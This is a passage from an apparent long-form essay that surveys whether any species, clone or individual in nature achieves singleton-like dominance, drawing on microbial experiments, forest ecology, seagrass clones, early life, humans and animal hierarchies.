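The difference might have come from growing in liquid instead of on a surface. To check, the researchers used a third set of plates and pressed each one onto the velvet several times at different angles, which scrambled the patches. The results were very similar to those in the flasks, so mixing destroyed the diversity.

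The experiment lasted only a week, or about 66 generations. The researchers stopped it because sensitive cells were evolving resistance, which could have changed the relationships between the strains. The experiment shows that local interaction can keep the cycle going for a while, but not that it can do so over evolutionary time.

Reichenbach, Mobilia and Frey (2007), in *Mobility promotes and jeopardizes biodiversity in rock–paper–scissors games*, modeled three types of individuals that move around and compete in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. All three types persist if movement is slow, but only one survives above a critical level of mobility. Evidence from nature is less clear. The Scientist's *Bacterial rock-paper-scissors* reports a 2004 study that found signs of a similar cycle among *E. coli* in the guts of mice, though other researchers were not convinced.

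### Enemies of whatever is common

A common species is easier for its enemies to find. Suppose a virus can infect only one strain of bacteria and releases 100 new particles from each cell it kills. The virus will spread if more than one in a hundred of those particles infects another cell, which is more likely when the strain is abundant. The virus may then reduce the strain until it is too rare to sustain an epidemic. Microbiologists call this idea "kill the winner".

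A 2010 study of four ponds and salt pans by Beltran Rodriguez-Brito and colleagues partly supports it. The most abundant microbial species stayed abundant, but the strains within them rose and fell, as did the viruses. Viruses may therefore prevent a single clone from taking over without stopping its species from dominating. This matters for the test of unity because a clone's members have the same evolutionary interests but are also vulnerable to the same infections.

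In the early 1970s, the ecologists Daniel Janzen and Joseph Connell independently proposed that insects and diseases gather around adult trees and kill nearby seedlings of the same species. Seedlings of other species would then have a better chance there, making it hard for any one species to take over the forest.

In a study published in 2014, Robert Bagchi and colleagues tested this in a rainforest in Belize by spraying small plots with fungicide or insecticide and comparing the seedlings that emerged there with those in untreated plots. Fungicide reduced seedling diversity and weakened the disadvantage of growing among many plants of the same species. Insecticide changed which species were common but did not clearly reduce diversity. Fungi, or the fungus-like organisms that the fungicide also kills, were therefore helping rare species in that forest.

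A predator can preserve diversity even if it doesn't target whichever species is most common. On the rocky coast of Washington State, Robert Paine repeatedly removed the starfish *Pisaster ochraceus* from a strip of shore about eight metres long. In 1966 he reported that the number of species on the strip had fallen from fifteen to eight as mussels crowded out the others, while nearby shore with starfish showed no such loss.

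Starfish protect the other species because they eat mussels, the strongest competitors for space. A predator that preferred the weaker competitors would probably have reduced diversity. Paine's result fits Hutchinson's condition for coexistence under predation, which was that a predator limits one competitor while the other escapes it or has a different predator.

### Bacteria with few natural enemies

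If enemies keep common organisms in check, an organism that escaped most of them might spread much further. Mirror bacteria are the most extreme proposed example. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium, which no one has made, would use the opposite form of each.

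Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that mirror bacteria could spread through many ecosystems. Natural viruses could not infect them, because a virus has to use its host's molecular machinery. Many predators might be unable to eat them, and most antibiotics made by other microbes might not work on them. Animal and plant immune systems might also respond weakly, because they recognise invaders partly by the shapes of their molecules. Infected animals could carry the bacteria to new places.

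Mirror bacteria would also have a serious disadvantage, because many of the sugars and amino acids in nature would have the wrong handedness for them to use. Adamala and colleagues reply that many environments contain enough nutrients without handedness to support growth. Lower mortality could also make up for poor feeding. If a mirror bacterium multiplied half as fast on the same food as a natural competitor but also lost its members half as fast, the two would have the same break-even food level, the R* = (d + r)/k from the last section.

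No one has measured those rates, so the argument shows that a large invasion is possible but not how likely it is. Adamala and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is uncertain and say that most of them were sceptical at first. Katarzyna Adamala herself had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Stanford University (2024) described the possibility as far in the future, and two of the paper's authors later wrote in Think Global Health that it was 10 to 30 years away.

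Some scientists disagreed with the group's proposed restrictions. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, argued in *Nature* in 2025 that mirror organisms were a distant prospect and that broad restrictions could hold back useful research. His objection is mainly about research policy and does not settle whether mirror bacteria would spread if they existed.

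Even in the worst case, where mirror bacteria drive many species to extinction, they would not become a singleton. Adamala and colleagues expect the bacteria to evolve and diversify as they spread, so they would compete with one another rather than act as a single agent.

### Is diversity just slow drift?

In *The Unified Neutral Theory of Biodiversity and Biogeography* (2001), the ecologist Stephen Hubbell challenged the assumption behind most of these explanations. He modelled a forest in which nothing favours rare species and every tree has the same chances of reproducing and dying, whatever its species. His model is close to the Moran process. When a tree dies, the offspring of another randomly chosen tree replaces it. Occasionally the replacement comes from outside the local forest, and new species sometimes arise in the wider region.

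Drift keeps eliminating species in this model, but immigrants and new species replace them. The number of species depends on θ, which is twice the number of individuals in the region multiplied by the rate at which new species arise. A random sample of J individuals from the region should contain roughly

θ ln(1 + J/θ)

species. With a θ of 50, a sample of 20,000 trees should contain about 300. A local forest should have somewhat fewer, because most of its seeds come from nearby trees. The 50-hectare plot that Hubbell studied on Barro Colorado Island, in Panama, had about 21,000 trees of some 225 species, and his model reproduced both that total and the pattern of common and rare species quite well.

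This success makes it risky to infer a balancing force from the number of species alone. In Chesson's terms, neutral theory is the case in which ρ and f both equal 1, so no species can outcompete another, but none tends to recover when it becomes rare. Every species in Hubbell's forest will eventually disappear, but the forest can stay diverse indefinitely because new species replace the lost ones.

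The evidence for Hubbell's neutral theory is weaker than its good fit suggests, because models with niches can produce very similar patterns of abundance. Drift from a single tree is also too slow to explain why some tree species in the Amazon have more than a billion individuals. It would take on the order of a billion generations, which is longer than the Earth has existed. The theory can avoid part of this problem if new species begin as large populations, for example when a barrier splits an existing species in two.

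Experiments that change how common a type is provide a better test of neutral theory. Under that theory, cultures of L and S that started at 10:1 and 1:10 should have stayed near those ratios, apart from drift, but they converged. Drift is also far too slow to explain the changes in Lenski's flasks. Markov estimates their effective population size at about ten million, so a neutral mutation would need roughly ten million generations to take over. The Belize seedlings don't fit neutral theory either, because their chances depended on how many of their own kind grew around them.

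Neutral theory probably describes some very similar species fairly well, especially over short periods. It is not a good general explanation of why competitors persist, because there is direct evidence that rare types recover in several quite different systems. Even if it were right, it would not mean that competitors coexist permanently everywhere. Without immigration or new species, drift would leave a forest of 1,000 trees with one species after about 1,000 generations on average, or 50,000 years if a generation takes 50 years.

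### Small, uniform and closed arenas

Most of these mechanisms need space, variety or a connection to somewhere else. Species can't coexist through differences in nutrient supply if the supply is the same everywhere, or through changing seasons if conditions are constant. A rock-paper-scissors cycle breaks down when the habitat is well mixed. In a small habitat, one type may die out by chance even without mixing, which also ends the cycle.

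Predators and prey do not reliably coexist in a small, closed space. In another experiment, Gause put the predatory microbe *Didinium* in tubes with *Paramecium*. The *Didinium* ate all the *Paramecium* and then starved. When he gave the *Paramecium* a place to hide, the *Didinium* still starved, but the hidden *Paramecium* survived and multiplied. The two species coexisted only when he repeatedly added new individuals of both.

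A habitat's small size matters less if organisms can enter from outside. Hutchinson cited surveys of lakes in Finland and Indonesia that found no relationship between a lake's area and its number of phytoplankton species. He suggested that algae keep entering the open water from the shore and the bottom, and a small lake has a lot of shore for its size.

By-products are the main exception, because the competitors produce the variety themselves. Lenski's flasks are small, well mixed and closed to immigrants, yet most came to contain more than one lasting lineage. *Molecular Evolutionary Dynamics of Energy Limited Microorganisms* reports that such lineages took an average of about 16,000 generations to emerge in Lenski's experiment, and that none emerged in its own well-mixed flasks over about 3,000 generations. Conditions in Lenski's flasks also vary over time, since each day begins with plenty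 of glucose and ends with none. S depends on that daily change and on a food that makes L excrete acetate.

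## How dominant has any one species or lineage become?

Most natural habitats are larger and more varied than Lenski's flasks, so single-species ecosystems should be very rare. Biologists may have found one in a South African gold mine.

### Alone in the rock

In *Environmental genomics reveals a single species ecosystem deep within the Earth*, Chivian, Brodie and colleagues (2008) analysed water from a fracture 2.8 km down in the Mponeng mine, near Johannesburg. They filtered about 5,600 litres and sequenced the DNA left on the filter. More than 99.9% of the microbes belonged to one bacterial species, *Candidatus* Desulforudis audaxviator. By their most cautious estimate, it outnumbered any other species by about 5,000 to 1.

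Desulforudis can live alone like this because it has genes for every process it needs, whereas many bacteria need substances that other organisms make. It gets energy by reacting sulfate with hydrogen, which can come from the radioactive decay of uranium, according to *Microbial ecology of the deep terrestrial subsurface*. It can also make all its own amino acids and use carbon and nitrogen from inorganic sources. Its ancestors picked up some of these genes from archaea, a separate group of single-celled organisms.

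Desulforudis easily qualifies as dominant by its share of the community, but there is little evidence that it excludes rivals. The water in the Mponeng fracture is about 60°C and has no oxygen, and food is so scarce that cells at such depths may divide only once every 100 to 1,000 years. Few organisms could get in or survive there. The same species is the most common one in groundwater 975 m below central Sweden, but other species live there too. *Candidatus Desulforudis audaxviator dominates a 975 m deep groundwater community* reports 26 reconstructed genomes from that water. Desulforudis therefore probably has the Mponeng fracture to itself because of the fracture's location, not because it can keep competitors out.

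It may not be completely alone. Chivian and colleagues' filter had pores 0.2 micrometres wide, which would have let viruses and very small cells through. The researchers could also have missed organisms attached to the rock.

Its dominance has lasted many years but perhaps relatively few generations. *Advances in Defining Ecosystem Functions of the Terrestrial Subsurface Biosphere* gives ages of 1.5 to 23 million years for fracture waters in the region. If the cells divide once every 1,000 years, 23 million years is only 23,000 generations, well under half as many as Good and colleagues studied in Lenski's flasks.

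Desulforudis also evolves very slowly. *Evolutionary stasis of a deep subsurface microbial lineage* compares genomes from Africa, North America and Eurasia and finds them more than 99.2% identical, although the populations may have been separated for 55 to 165 million years. The most plausible explanation is very accurate DNA copying and repair. A population that hardly mutates seldom produces a better competitor, so one type can stay dominant without suppressing rivals. There is no evidence that these genetically similar cells act together, and they have few neighbours to control.

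### Forests with one main tree

A hectare of tropical lowland forest can hold more than 250 species of tree. Yet in parts of the Congo basin, a single species, *Gilbertiodendron dewevrei*, makes up 63–90% of the canopy trees in blocks of up to several thousand hectares. *The spatial propagation and increasing dominance of Gilbertiodendron dewevrei* (Glick, Umunay and colleagues, 2023) used tree measurements taken in three ten-hectare plots between 1994 and 2007 to test whether these blocks were expanding. The blocks' edges advanced by an average of 0.31 metres a year. At that rate, they would take about 3,200 years to advance one kilometre.

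In the Belize experiment, fungi made it harder for seedlings to grow among their own kind, but *Gilbertiodendron* seedlings seem to benefit from growing near theirs. The tree's heavy seeds fall close to the parent and carry enough reserves for the seedlings to grow through a deep layer of slowly rotting leaves, which may stop other species. The seedlings tolerate deep shade and share many of the root fungi that supply their parents with nutrients. These traits should make the species more successful where it is already common, a pattern called positive frequency dependence. Ecologists still disagree about the full explanation, though *Soil Does Not Explain Monodominance in a Central African Tropical Forest* argues against the idea that the tree simply prefers a certain soil.

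*Gilbertiodendron* takes most of the light without eliminating the other trees. According to *Mixed-Forest Species Establishment in a Monodominant Forest in Central Africa*, large areas of *Gilbertiodendron* forest in the Ituri Forest of the Democratic Republic of the Congo hold about as many tree species as the mixed forest next to them, though the other species are much less common.

Forests like this are unusual even in the tropics. *Rarity of monodominance in hyperdiverse Amazonian forests* (ter Steege, Henkel and colleagues, 2019) examined 1,946 plots, most of them about a hectare, and found that one species made up more than half of the trees in only 50 of them, or 2.6%. Of the 5,029 species, 26 reached that level in any plot. The exact percentage is uncertain because some researchers had set up plots to study such forests, while others may have avoided them in favour of diverse ones.

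Dominance was highest on the soil types that cover the smallest areas of Amazonia. Ter Steege and colleagues had expected this, because fewer species adapt to a soil that covers little ground, and a tree that copes well with one difficult soil is usually a poor competitor on others. A tree that dominates a rare soil is therefore poorly suited to spread onto more common ones. *First evidence of a monodominant (Englerodendron, Amherstieae, Detarioideae, Leguminosae) tropical moist forest* describes fossils from Ethiopia which show that forests with one main tree already existed 21.73 million years ago, yet no tree has taken over the tropics since.

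Amazonia has a small group of very common tree species rather than a single dominant one. *Hyperdominance in the Amazonian tree flora* (2013), a study led by Hans ter Steege, estimated that 227 of the region's roughly 16,000 tree species, or 1.4%, account for half of all its trees. *The impact of species complexes on tree abundance patterns in Amazonia* puts the total at about 390 billion trees, so these "hyperdominant" species average about 860 million trees each, or only 0.2% of the total.

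Tropical forests elsewhere are similarly uneven. Cooper, Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent patterns of common species across tropical tree communities*, estimated that half of the trees belong to 104 species in their African study region and 278 in their Southeast Asian one. The concentration is even greater when measured by carbon. *Hyperdominance in Amazonian forest carbon cycling* finds that about 1% of Amazonian tree species store half of the carbon in the trees, partly because some species grow very large.

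The hyperdominant species do not together amount to a singleton. Most grow in one type of habitat and are dominant in only one or two regions, and they compete where they meet. Some may not be single species. *Revisiting the hyperdominance of Neotropical tree species* reports that one of them is several lineages with different traits and ranges, some of them rare. The Amazon fits the idea of many niches with a leading competitor in each, except that the leading species usually shares its niche with many others.

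### A clone 180 kilometres long

A clone should have less internal conflict than a species of tree. The most widespread clone known is a seagrass, Poseidon's ribbon weed (*Posidonia australis*), in Shark Bay, Western Australia. *Extensive polyploid clonality was a successful strategy for seagrass* (Edgeloe, Severn-Ellis and colleagues, 2022) compared about 18,000 positions in the DNA of shoots from ten meadows. The shoots from nine of the meadows were almost identical and belonged to one clone, which spans at least 180 km. The bay has about 200 square kilometres of *Posidonia* meadow in total.

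The clone had an unusual opportunity when rising seas flooded the bay about 8,500 years ago, creating a large area of shallow, sheltered sand with no established seagrass. It also has 40 chromosomes instead of the usual 20, probably because two species hybridised and their offspring kept the full set from each. The extra genes may help it tolerate the bay's heat and high salinity. The clone spreads through rhizomes, horizontal stems that send up new shoots, so it doesn't need a partner or seeds.

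Edgeloe and colleagues estimated from the growth rate of rhizomes that the clone is at most 4,500 years old. This figure is uncertain, and rhizome growth alone can't explain the clone's spread. At 35 cm a year, the top of the range they used, the edge of a meadow would advance only about 3 km in 8,500 years. Pieces presumably broke off, drifted and took root elsewhere.

The clone does not dominate Shark Bay as a whole. The bay has twelve seagrass species, and another, *Amphibolis antarctica*, also forms large meadows. A marine heatwave in the summer of 2010–11 led to the loss of 1,310 square kilometres of dense seagrass, mostly *Amphibolis*. That is more than six times the area of all the *Posidonia* meadows. The clone has not excluded its closest relatives either, because *Posidonia* with 20 chromosomes still grows in the tenth meadow.

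The seagrass clone is only slightly more unified than a species of tree. Its shoots are genetically identical apart from a few mutations that may have built up in different places, so they have nearly the same evolutionary interests. But the meadows are no longer connected, and a shoot at one end of the bay can't respond to what happens at the other.

### Bacteria that changed the air

Cyanobacteria have changed the planet's chemistry more than any other organism. They use sunlight to split water and release oxygen as waste. Other photosynthetic bacteria depend on scarcer ingredients, such as hydrogen, sulfide or dissolved iron, so using water allowed cyanobacteria to grow across most of the Earth's sunlit surface. Westall (2025) concludes in *What the earliest evidence for life tells us about the early evolution* that most geological evidence puts the origin of this kind of photosynthesis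 between 3.2 and 2.8 billion years ago.

For hundreds of millions of years, volcanic gases and dissolved iron removed oxygen about as fast as cyanobacteria produced it. Roughly 2.4 billion years ago, oxygen began to accumulate in the atmosphere, a change geologists call the Great Oxidation Event. Some of the best evidence comes from sulfur. In 2000, James Farquhar, Huiming Bao and Mark Thiemens reported that very old rocks contain an unusual mixture of sulfur isotopes that younger rocks lack. This mixture forms when ultraviolet light breaks up volcanic gases in air with almost no oxygen.

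Oxygen was poisonous to many of the organisms alive at the time. It may also have caused a severe ice age by destroying the methane that had kept the planet warm. People often describe the event as a mass extinction, but microbes leave too few recognisable fossils to show how many lineages died out. Many lineages that couldn't tolerate oxygen survived in places it didn't reach. Their successors live in mud, in animal guts and deep underground. Desulforudis still lacks a complete set of defences against oxygen.

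The waste oxygen also created new ways to live. An organism that breaks down sugar with oxygen gets roughly fifteen times as much usable energy as one that ferments it, and large, active animals depend on that extra energy. In Lenski's flask, the L bacteria similarly created a niche for S by releasing acetate.

Cyanobacteria therefore had an enormous influence without exercising control in Bostrom's sense. They couldn't withhold oxygen from a competitor or produce less of it when it harmed them. They were also many species, which competed with one another for light and nutrients. Pedro Flombaum and colleagues estimated in 2013 that two groups of cyanobacteria, *Prochlorococcus* and *Synechococcus*, still carry out about a quarter of the ocean's photosynthetic production. But their early success did not stop algae and land plants from capturing most of the sunlight used in photosynthesis,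 with chloroplasts descended from cyanobacteria.

### The ancestor of everything alive

All known cellular life seems to descend from one ancestor, which biologists call the last universal common ancestor, or LUCA. Organisms as different as bacteria and whales use almost the same genetic code and build their proteins from nearly the same set of twenty amino acids. This looks like a total takeover by one lineage, since LUCA's descendants occupy every known habitat and no other cellular lineage from its time appears to have survived.

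Common descent doesn't require a takeover, though. As in the Moran process, the number of original lineages with living descendants can only fall.

Suppose life started ten separate times, and every lineage splits at an average rate λ and dies out at the same rate. The probability that a given founder still has descendants after time t is

1/(1 + λt).

In this model, if a lineage splits once every 10 million years on average, a founder has a 1 in 401 chance of having descendants after 4 billion years. Life that starts with ten founders has only about a 2.5% chance of surviving that long. If it does survive, there is about a 99% chance that everything alive descends from one founder, whose lineage lasted by luck rather than because it was superior.

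In *Multiple Origins of Life* (1983), the palaeontologists David Raup and James Valentine calculated that if life had as many as ten independent origins, all but one of the resulting lineages would probably have died out by chance. If lineages split more often than they died out, more of the founders would survive, and competition might be needed to explain why only one did. Common ancestry is therefore compatible with a takeover but is weak evidence for one.

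Which organism counts as LUCA also depends on what happened after its death. LUCA's descendants split into bacteria and archaea. If all life except bacteria died out tomorrow, LUCA would be a more recent organism, the last common ancestor of today's bacteria, even though that organism itself would be no different.

Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues (2024), in *The nature of the last universal common ancestor*, estimated that LUCA lived about 4.2 billion years ago. They used genes that had duplicated before LUCA's time. LUCA's genome contained both copies, so each later split between lineages appears twice in the genetic record, which makes the split easier to date. They calibrated the rate of genetic change with fossils and other geological evidence.

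They then compared the family trees of thousands of genes with a tree of 700 bacteria and archaea, allowing for genes that had moved between lineages. From this they estimated the probability that LUCA had each gene. LUCA probably had about 2,600 proteins, as many as some modern bacteria. These included 19 families of proteins related to a system that bacteria now use to cut up the genetic material of viruses, so viruses were probably already attacking LUCA.

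Moody and colleagues infer that LUCA, the last universal common ancestor of living organisms, was part of an established ecosystem. It probably made acetate, which other microbes could have eaten, and it may have fed on organic matter from other organisms. Its contemporaries left no descendants among the organisms biologists have sampled, though some of their genes may have passed into LUCA's descendants and survived there.

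This reconstruction is fairly good evidence that LUCA was a complex cell, but the evidence for its neighbours is less direct. Researchers can't reconstruct lineages that left no descendants, so they infer them from what LUCA ate, what it excreted and what attacked it. Delaye (2024), in *The Unfinished Reconstructed Nature of the Last Universal Common Ancestor*, notes that different methods give only partly overlapping lists of ancient proteins. Becerra and Goldman (2024), in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Early Evolution*, describe LUCA's ecological niche as still contested.

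Whatever LUCA's neighbours were like, its descendants are far from being a single agent. They include the diatoms, bacteria, mussels and starfish of the earlier sections, and they have competed with and eaten one another throughout their history.

### Humans

Humans are the strongest candidate for a dominant species, although they make up very little of the living world by weight. Yinon Bar-On, Rob Phillips and Ron Milo estimated in *The biomass distribution on Earth* (2018) that living things contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, of which plants hold 450 billion and humans 0.06 billion. The human share is about 0.01%, not much more than that of a single species of Antarctic krill.

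Among mammals, the picture is very different. Lior Greenspoon and colleagues updated the estimates in *The global biomass of wild mammals* (2023).

| Group | Live weight (million tonnes) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Livestock | 630 | 58% |
| Humans | 390 | 36% |
| Wild marine mammals | 40 | 4% |
| Wild land mammals | 22 | 2% |

Humans and their domesticated mammals have outweighed wild mammals by a wide margin for less than 175 years, or about seven human generations. In a 2025 study, Greenspoon and colleagues estimated that the two groups weighed about the same in 1850, at around 200 million tonnes each.

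Plant growth is a better measure of share because nearly all animals ultimately depend on it. Fridolin Krausmann and colleagues estimated in 2013 that humans appropriated 13% of the potential production of land plants in 1910 and 25% in 2005. These figures overstate how much people use, because besides crops, timber and grazing they include growth lost where people have replaced the natural vegetation with something less productive. Even so, biologists know of no other animal species that takes a comparable share.

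Humans can spread into very different environments partly because their niche is flexible. Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich argued in *The cultural niche* (2011) that people adapt to new places mainly by learning from one another and building on what earlier generations knew. A tree that does well on white sand usually can't compete on clay, but people can live in the Arctic or the Sahara without evolving into separate species. This is the best evidence that a winner can expand far beyond its original niche.

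Humans also do well on exclusion. About 100,000 years ago, *Homo sapiens* shared the world with several other kinds of human, including Neanderthals in Europe and western Asia, Denisovans further east and the small *Homo floresiensis* on the Indonesian island of Flores. All the others have disappeared. Neanderthals died out about 40,000 years ago, after overlapping with modern humans in Europe for several thousand years.

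The disappearance of the Neanderthals doesn't by itself prove that modern humans outcompeted them. Oren Kolodny and Marcus Feldman (2017) modelled two equally capable species, with a larger population in Africa sending repeated migrants into Eurasia, and found that chance alone was enough for the migrants to replace the Neanderthals. Krist Vaesen and colleagues found in 2019 that inbreeding and bad luck could have driven populations as small as the Neanderthals' extinct even without competition. The replacement also wasn't complete, since most people with ancestry outside Africa have about 2% Neanderthal DNA. Superior technology or larger social groups may still have helped modern humans, but we can't tell how much from the outcome alone.

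No other species today is in a position to take humanity's place, and people can kill or confine any large animal that threatens them. The present-day case for exclusion therefore doesn't depend on what happened to Neanderthals.

If dominance means control, humans are only partly dominant. Farmers decide what their cattle eat, where they live and which of them breed. Cattle together weigh at least as much as all the world's people but control nothing of importance, so a species can make up a large share of biomass because it is useful to the species that controls it. People have far less control over microbes and pests. Bacteria have evolved resistance to antibiotics, and rats live in most cities despite long efforts to get rid of them. Some of humanity's largest effects are also unintended. Global warming is a by-product of burning fossil fuels for energy, as oxygen was a by-product of photosynthesis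 in cyanobacteria.

Humanity falls short most clearly on unity, because it has no single decision-making agency. It has nearly 200 states, most of them with their own armed forces, and the most dangerous rivals of any human group are other humans. The figures for biomass and plant production add together the resources of people who often want incompatible things. If a singleton emerged among humans, it would have to be a government, an alliance or some other organisation that could direct the rest of humanity.

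People sometimes act together on a global scale. The World Health Organization coordinated a campaign that eliminated smallpox by 1980, with vaccines from both the Soviet Union and the United States. Throughout the campaign, the two countries kept thousands of nuclear weapons ready to use against each other.

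## Does one individual ever control an animal group?

The human species has never had a single ruler, but one individual might control a smaller group, such as a nest, a pack or a band of hunters. An individual animal counts as a single agent more easily than a species or a clone does, because one brain directs one body, but it has a harder time gaining and keeping power over others.

### Contests with one survivor

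Some contests among animals reliably end with one survivor. When a honeybee colony divides, the old queen leaves with some of the workers, and the rest raise several daughters to replace her. The first daughter to emerge kills her rivals in their cells. If several emerge together, they usually fight until one is left. *Self Assessment in Insects* (Dietemann, Zheng and colleagues, 2008) reports that rivals kill 44% of queens before they emerge, and that 36% of those that do emerge die in a duel. The researchers also put three queens in each of three small hives. In each hive, only one queen was still alive after between 8 minutes and 41 hours of fighting.

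Sand tiger sharks compete before birth. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Baby Sand Tiger Sharks Devour Their Siblings While Still in the Womb*, a mother's two uteri hold about a dozen embryos at first. In each uterus, the first embryo to reach about 10 centimetres eats its siblings and then the mother's unfertilised eggs. It is about a metre long at birth. Chapman, Wintner and colleagues (2013), in *The Behavioural and Genetic Mating System of the Sand Tiger Shark*, compared the DNA of 15 mothers and their litters. Three of the mothers had conceived by more than one male, but the large embryos in each of those litters all had the same father.

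In some bird species, one chick nearly always kills the other, which biologists call obligate siblicide. The older chick in an African black eagle nest hatches about three days before its sibling and attacks as soon as the younger one appears. In *Avian Siblicide*, Mock, Drummond and Stinson cite a chick that pecked its sibling 1,569 times in the three days the sibling lived. Only one of 200 recorded nests in which both eggs hatched produced two fledglings.

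All these contests happen in a small space that the loser can't easily leave. But a weak honeybee queen can sometimes avoid a fight by leaving with a second swarm.

A contest also produces a single winner only if one contestant can take the whole prize. Among Nazca boobies, seabirds of the eastern Pacific, the prize can't be shared because parents raise only one chick at a time. The older chick throws the younger out of the nest within days, according to *Perinatal Androgens and Adult Behavior Vary with Nestling Social System* (Müller, Brennecke and colleagues, 2008). But a honeybee nest can support several queens. When Dietemann's team cut off most of one mandible, which a queen needs to grip an opponent while stinging, three such queens lived together without fighting. Chinese beekeepers use this method because colonies with several queens are more productive.

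Heron chicks also compete over food that could be shared. Great blue heron chicks in Quebec eat small pieces of food straight from the parent's bill, and they fight hard over them. Chicks in Texas get prey too large to take this way and seldom fight. When researchers had great egrets raise Texas chicks on small pieces, the chicks attacked one another as siblicidal birds do. Fighting therefore depends less on the total amount of food than on whether a chick gains by intimidating its nestmates.

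An early lead usually decides who wins. The shark embryo grows by eating its rivals, so a lead helps it gain a larger one, as under the growth law with p above 1. *Bourgeois queens and high stakes games in the ant Aphaenogaster senilis* reports that the first-born queen usually survives in that species too. But Mock and colleagues think siblicide could probably evolve without a difference in size. When experimenters made cattle egret chicks hatch at the same time, the chicks fought more. A lead may mostly shorten the contest and reduce the fighting.

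Lethal competition between chicks is rare or absent in most bird families, according to Redondo, Romero and colleagues (2019) in *Broodmate aggression and life history variation in accipitrid birds of prey*. Even among blue-footed boobies, close relatives of the Nazca booby, 60% of two-chick broods fledge both chicks, according to *Parental overproduction allows siblicidal bird to adjust brood size*. Parents may be part of the reason. *Parent blue-footed boobies suppress siblicidal behavior of offspring* describes an experiment that swapped chicks between species and concludes that parents apparently stop early attacks. The study of brood sizes found no obvious interference by parents, so their role is unsettled.

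None of these winners goes on to control a group. The shark and the eagle have no one left to control, and the place where they won stops mattering once they leave it and meet the winners of other contests. The surviving honeybee queen has thousands of workers around her, but they can delay the emergence of queens, start swarms and force queens to leave with them.

### Pecking orders

Most animals that live in groups settle into a dominance hierarchy rather than killing their rivals. In a dominance hierarchy, some individuals regularly win confrontations with others and get first access to food or mates. The Norwegian zoologist Thorleif Schjelderup-Ebbe described this in hens in 1922 as a pecking order. One hen dominates another if she does all or nearly all of the pecking between them. The hierarchy is linear if the top hen dominates everyone, the second dominates everyone but the first,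 and so on.

Linear hierarchies are too common to be accidental. If a coin toss decided every relationship in a group of n animals, the chance of a linear hierarchy would be

n! / 2^(n(n−1)/2).

If each animal in a pair had an equal chance of being dominant, the probability of a linear hierarchy would be 37.5% for four animals but only about 1 in 6,700 for eight. Researchers often find linear hierarchies in groups of that size.

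Differences in strength between the animals could explain the hierarchy. Chase, Tovey and colleagues (2002) tested this idea with cichlid fish in *Individual differences versus social dynamics in the formation of animal dominance hierarchies*. They let the fish form a hierarchy, separated them for two weeks, long enough to forget one another, and put the same fish together again. If rank depended only on the individuals, the same hierarchy should have formed twice.

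*The Fragility of Individual-Based Explanations of Social Hierarchies* (Chase and Lindquist, 2016) summarises the results. In isolated pairs, the same fish won both times in 94% of cases. In groups of four, the same fish dominated both times in only 75% of the pairs, and 73% of the groups formed a different hierarchy the second time. Strength still had some effect, since chance alone would have repeated only about 50% of the relationships and about 4% of the hierarchies (four fish can be ranked in 24 ways).

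Another explanation is the winner effect, in which an animal that has won a fight becomes more likely to win the next, together with the loser effect, in which one that has lost becomes more likely to lose again. These effects could turn a lucky first victory into a high rank. Franz, McLean and colleagues report evidence for such self-organisation among wild male baboons in Amboseli, Kenya, in *Self organizing dominance hierarchies in a wild primate population*. But the effects can be weak in groups. In one cichlid species, fish that had lost before lost 87% of their next contests in isolated pairs but only 59% in groups of four, a rate not reliably different from chance.

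Chase and Lindquist think the order comes mainly from interactions among three animals at a time. Three hens sometimes peck one another in a rock-paper-scissors circle, like the three strains of *E. coli*. The circle soon breaks because one hen starts to dominate a hen that had dominated her. Simulated groups behaved much like real hens when circles turned into linear orders much faster than linear orders turned into circles. About half of the 14 hen groups lost their linear order at least once in 12 hours of observation.

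Species differ in how much an individual's traits affect its rank. In the fish groups studied in *Behavioural and neural correlates of social hierarchy formation in a sex-changing fish*, body size largely determined rank. Tibbetts, Pardo-Sanchez and Weise (2022) conclude in *The establishment and maintenance of dominance hierarchies* that attributes, conventions and self-organisation can all contribute to a hierarchy. A group may therefore predictably end up with a top animal even when no one could predict which one.

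Holding the top rank is also far from controlling the group. A hen that can drive any other hen off the food doesn't decide where the flock goes or what the others do when she isn't competing with them for food. She may not even eat most of it. *Integrating behaviour, physiology, and immune response to social stress in fish* notes that rainbow trout hierarchies can be despotic, with one fish dominating, or oligarchical, with a few sharing the top rank.

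### How much breeding can one animal keep?

Breeding is a better measure of dominance than pecking, because natural selection depends on breeding. Reproductive skew is the degree to which a few members of a group produce most of the offspring. It ranges from zero, when all members breed equally, to a maximum, when one does all the breeding.

Meerkats, small mongooses of southern Africa, have very high reproductive skew. They live in groups of up to 50, and the dominant female produces over 80% of the pups that survive to independence, according to *Exceptional endocrine profiles characterise the meerkat*. She does this by killing other females' pups, competing for resources and driving females out of the group.

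A dominant female meerkat can't stop subordinate females from trying to breed, and they routinely become pregnant. *Male immigration triggers increased growth in subordinate female meerkats* explains that some mate with roving males from neighbouring groups, though these attempts rarely succeed. The dominant female tends to evict a subordinate when the younger female's weight approaches her own.

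To keep that 80%, the dominant female normally gives up time and food, and expels females who would have helped to feed her young. *Suppressing subordinate reproduction provides benefits to dominants in cooperative societies of meerkats* reports an experiment in which researchers gave contraceptive injections to the subordinate females in 12 wild groups over three breeding attempts. The dominant females became less aggressive, evicted fewer subordinates and foraged more efficiently. They also gained more weight in pregnancy and had heavier pups.

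In theory, a dominant that needs helpers may do better by letting them breed. Suppose a dominant alone would raise 1 unit of offspring, a subordinate alone would raise x, and the two together raise k. If r is their relatedness, and each values the other's offspring at r times its own, the subordinate does at least as well by staying if its share of the breeding is at least

[x − r(k − 1)] / [k(1 − r)].

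With k = 2 and x = 0.6, an unrelated subordinate needs 30% of the group's breeding to stay, but a full sister with r = 0.5 needs only 10%, because she also gains from the dominant's offspring. If x is zero, because no one can breed outside the group, the dominant doesn't need to concede any breeding.

*Reproductive concessions between related and unrelated members promote eusociality in bees* finds this pattern in the orchid bee *Euglossa melanotricha*. Unrelated subordinates produced 53% of the offspring, daughters 28%, and sisters 22%. Under the model's assumptions, a dominant that produces only 47% of the offspring benefits from sharing a nest only if it raises more than 2.1 times as many young as she would alone.

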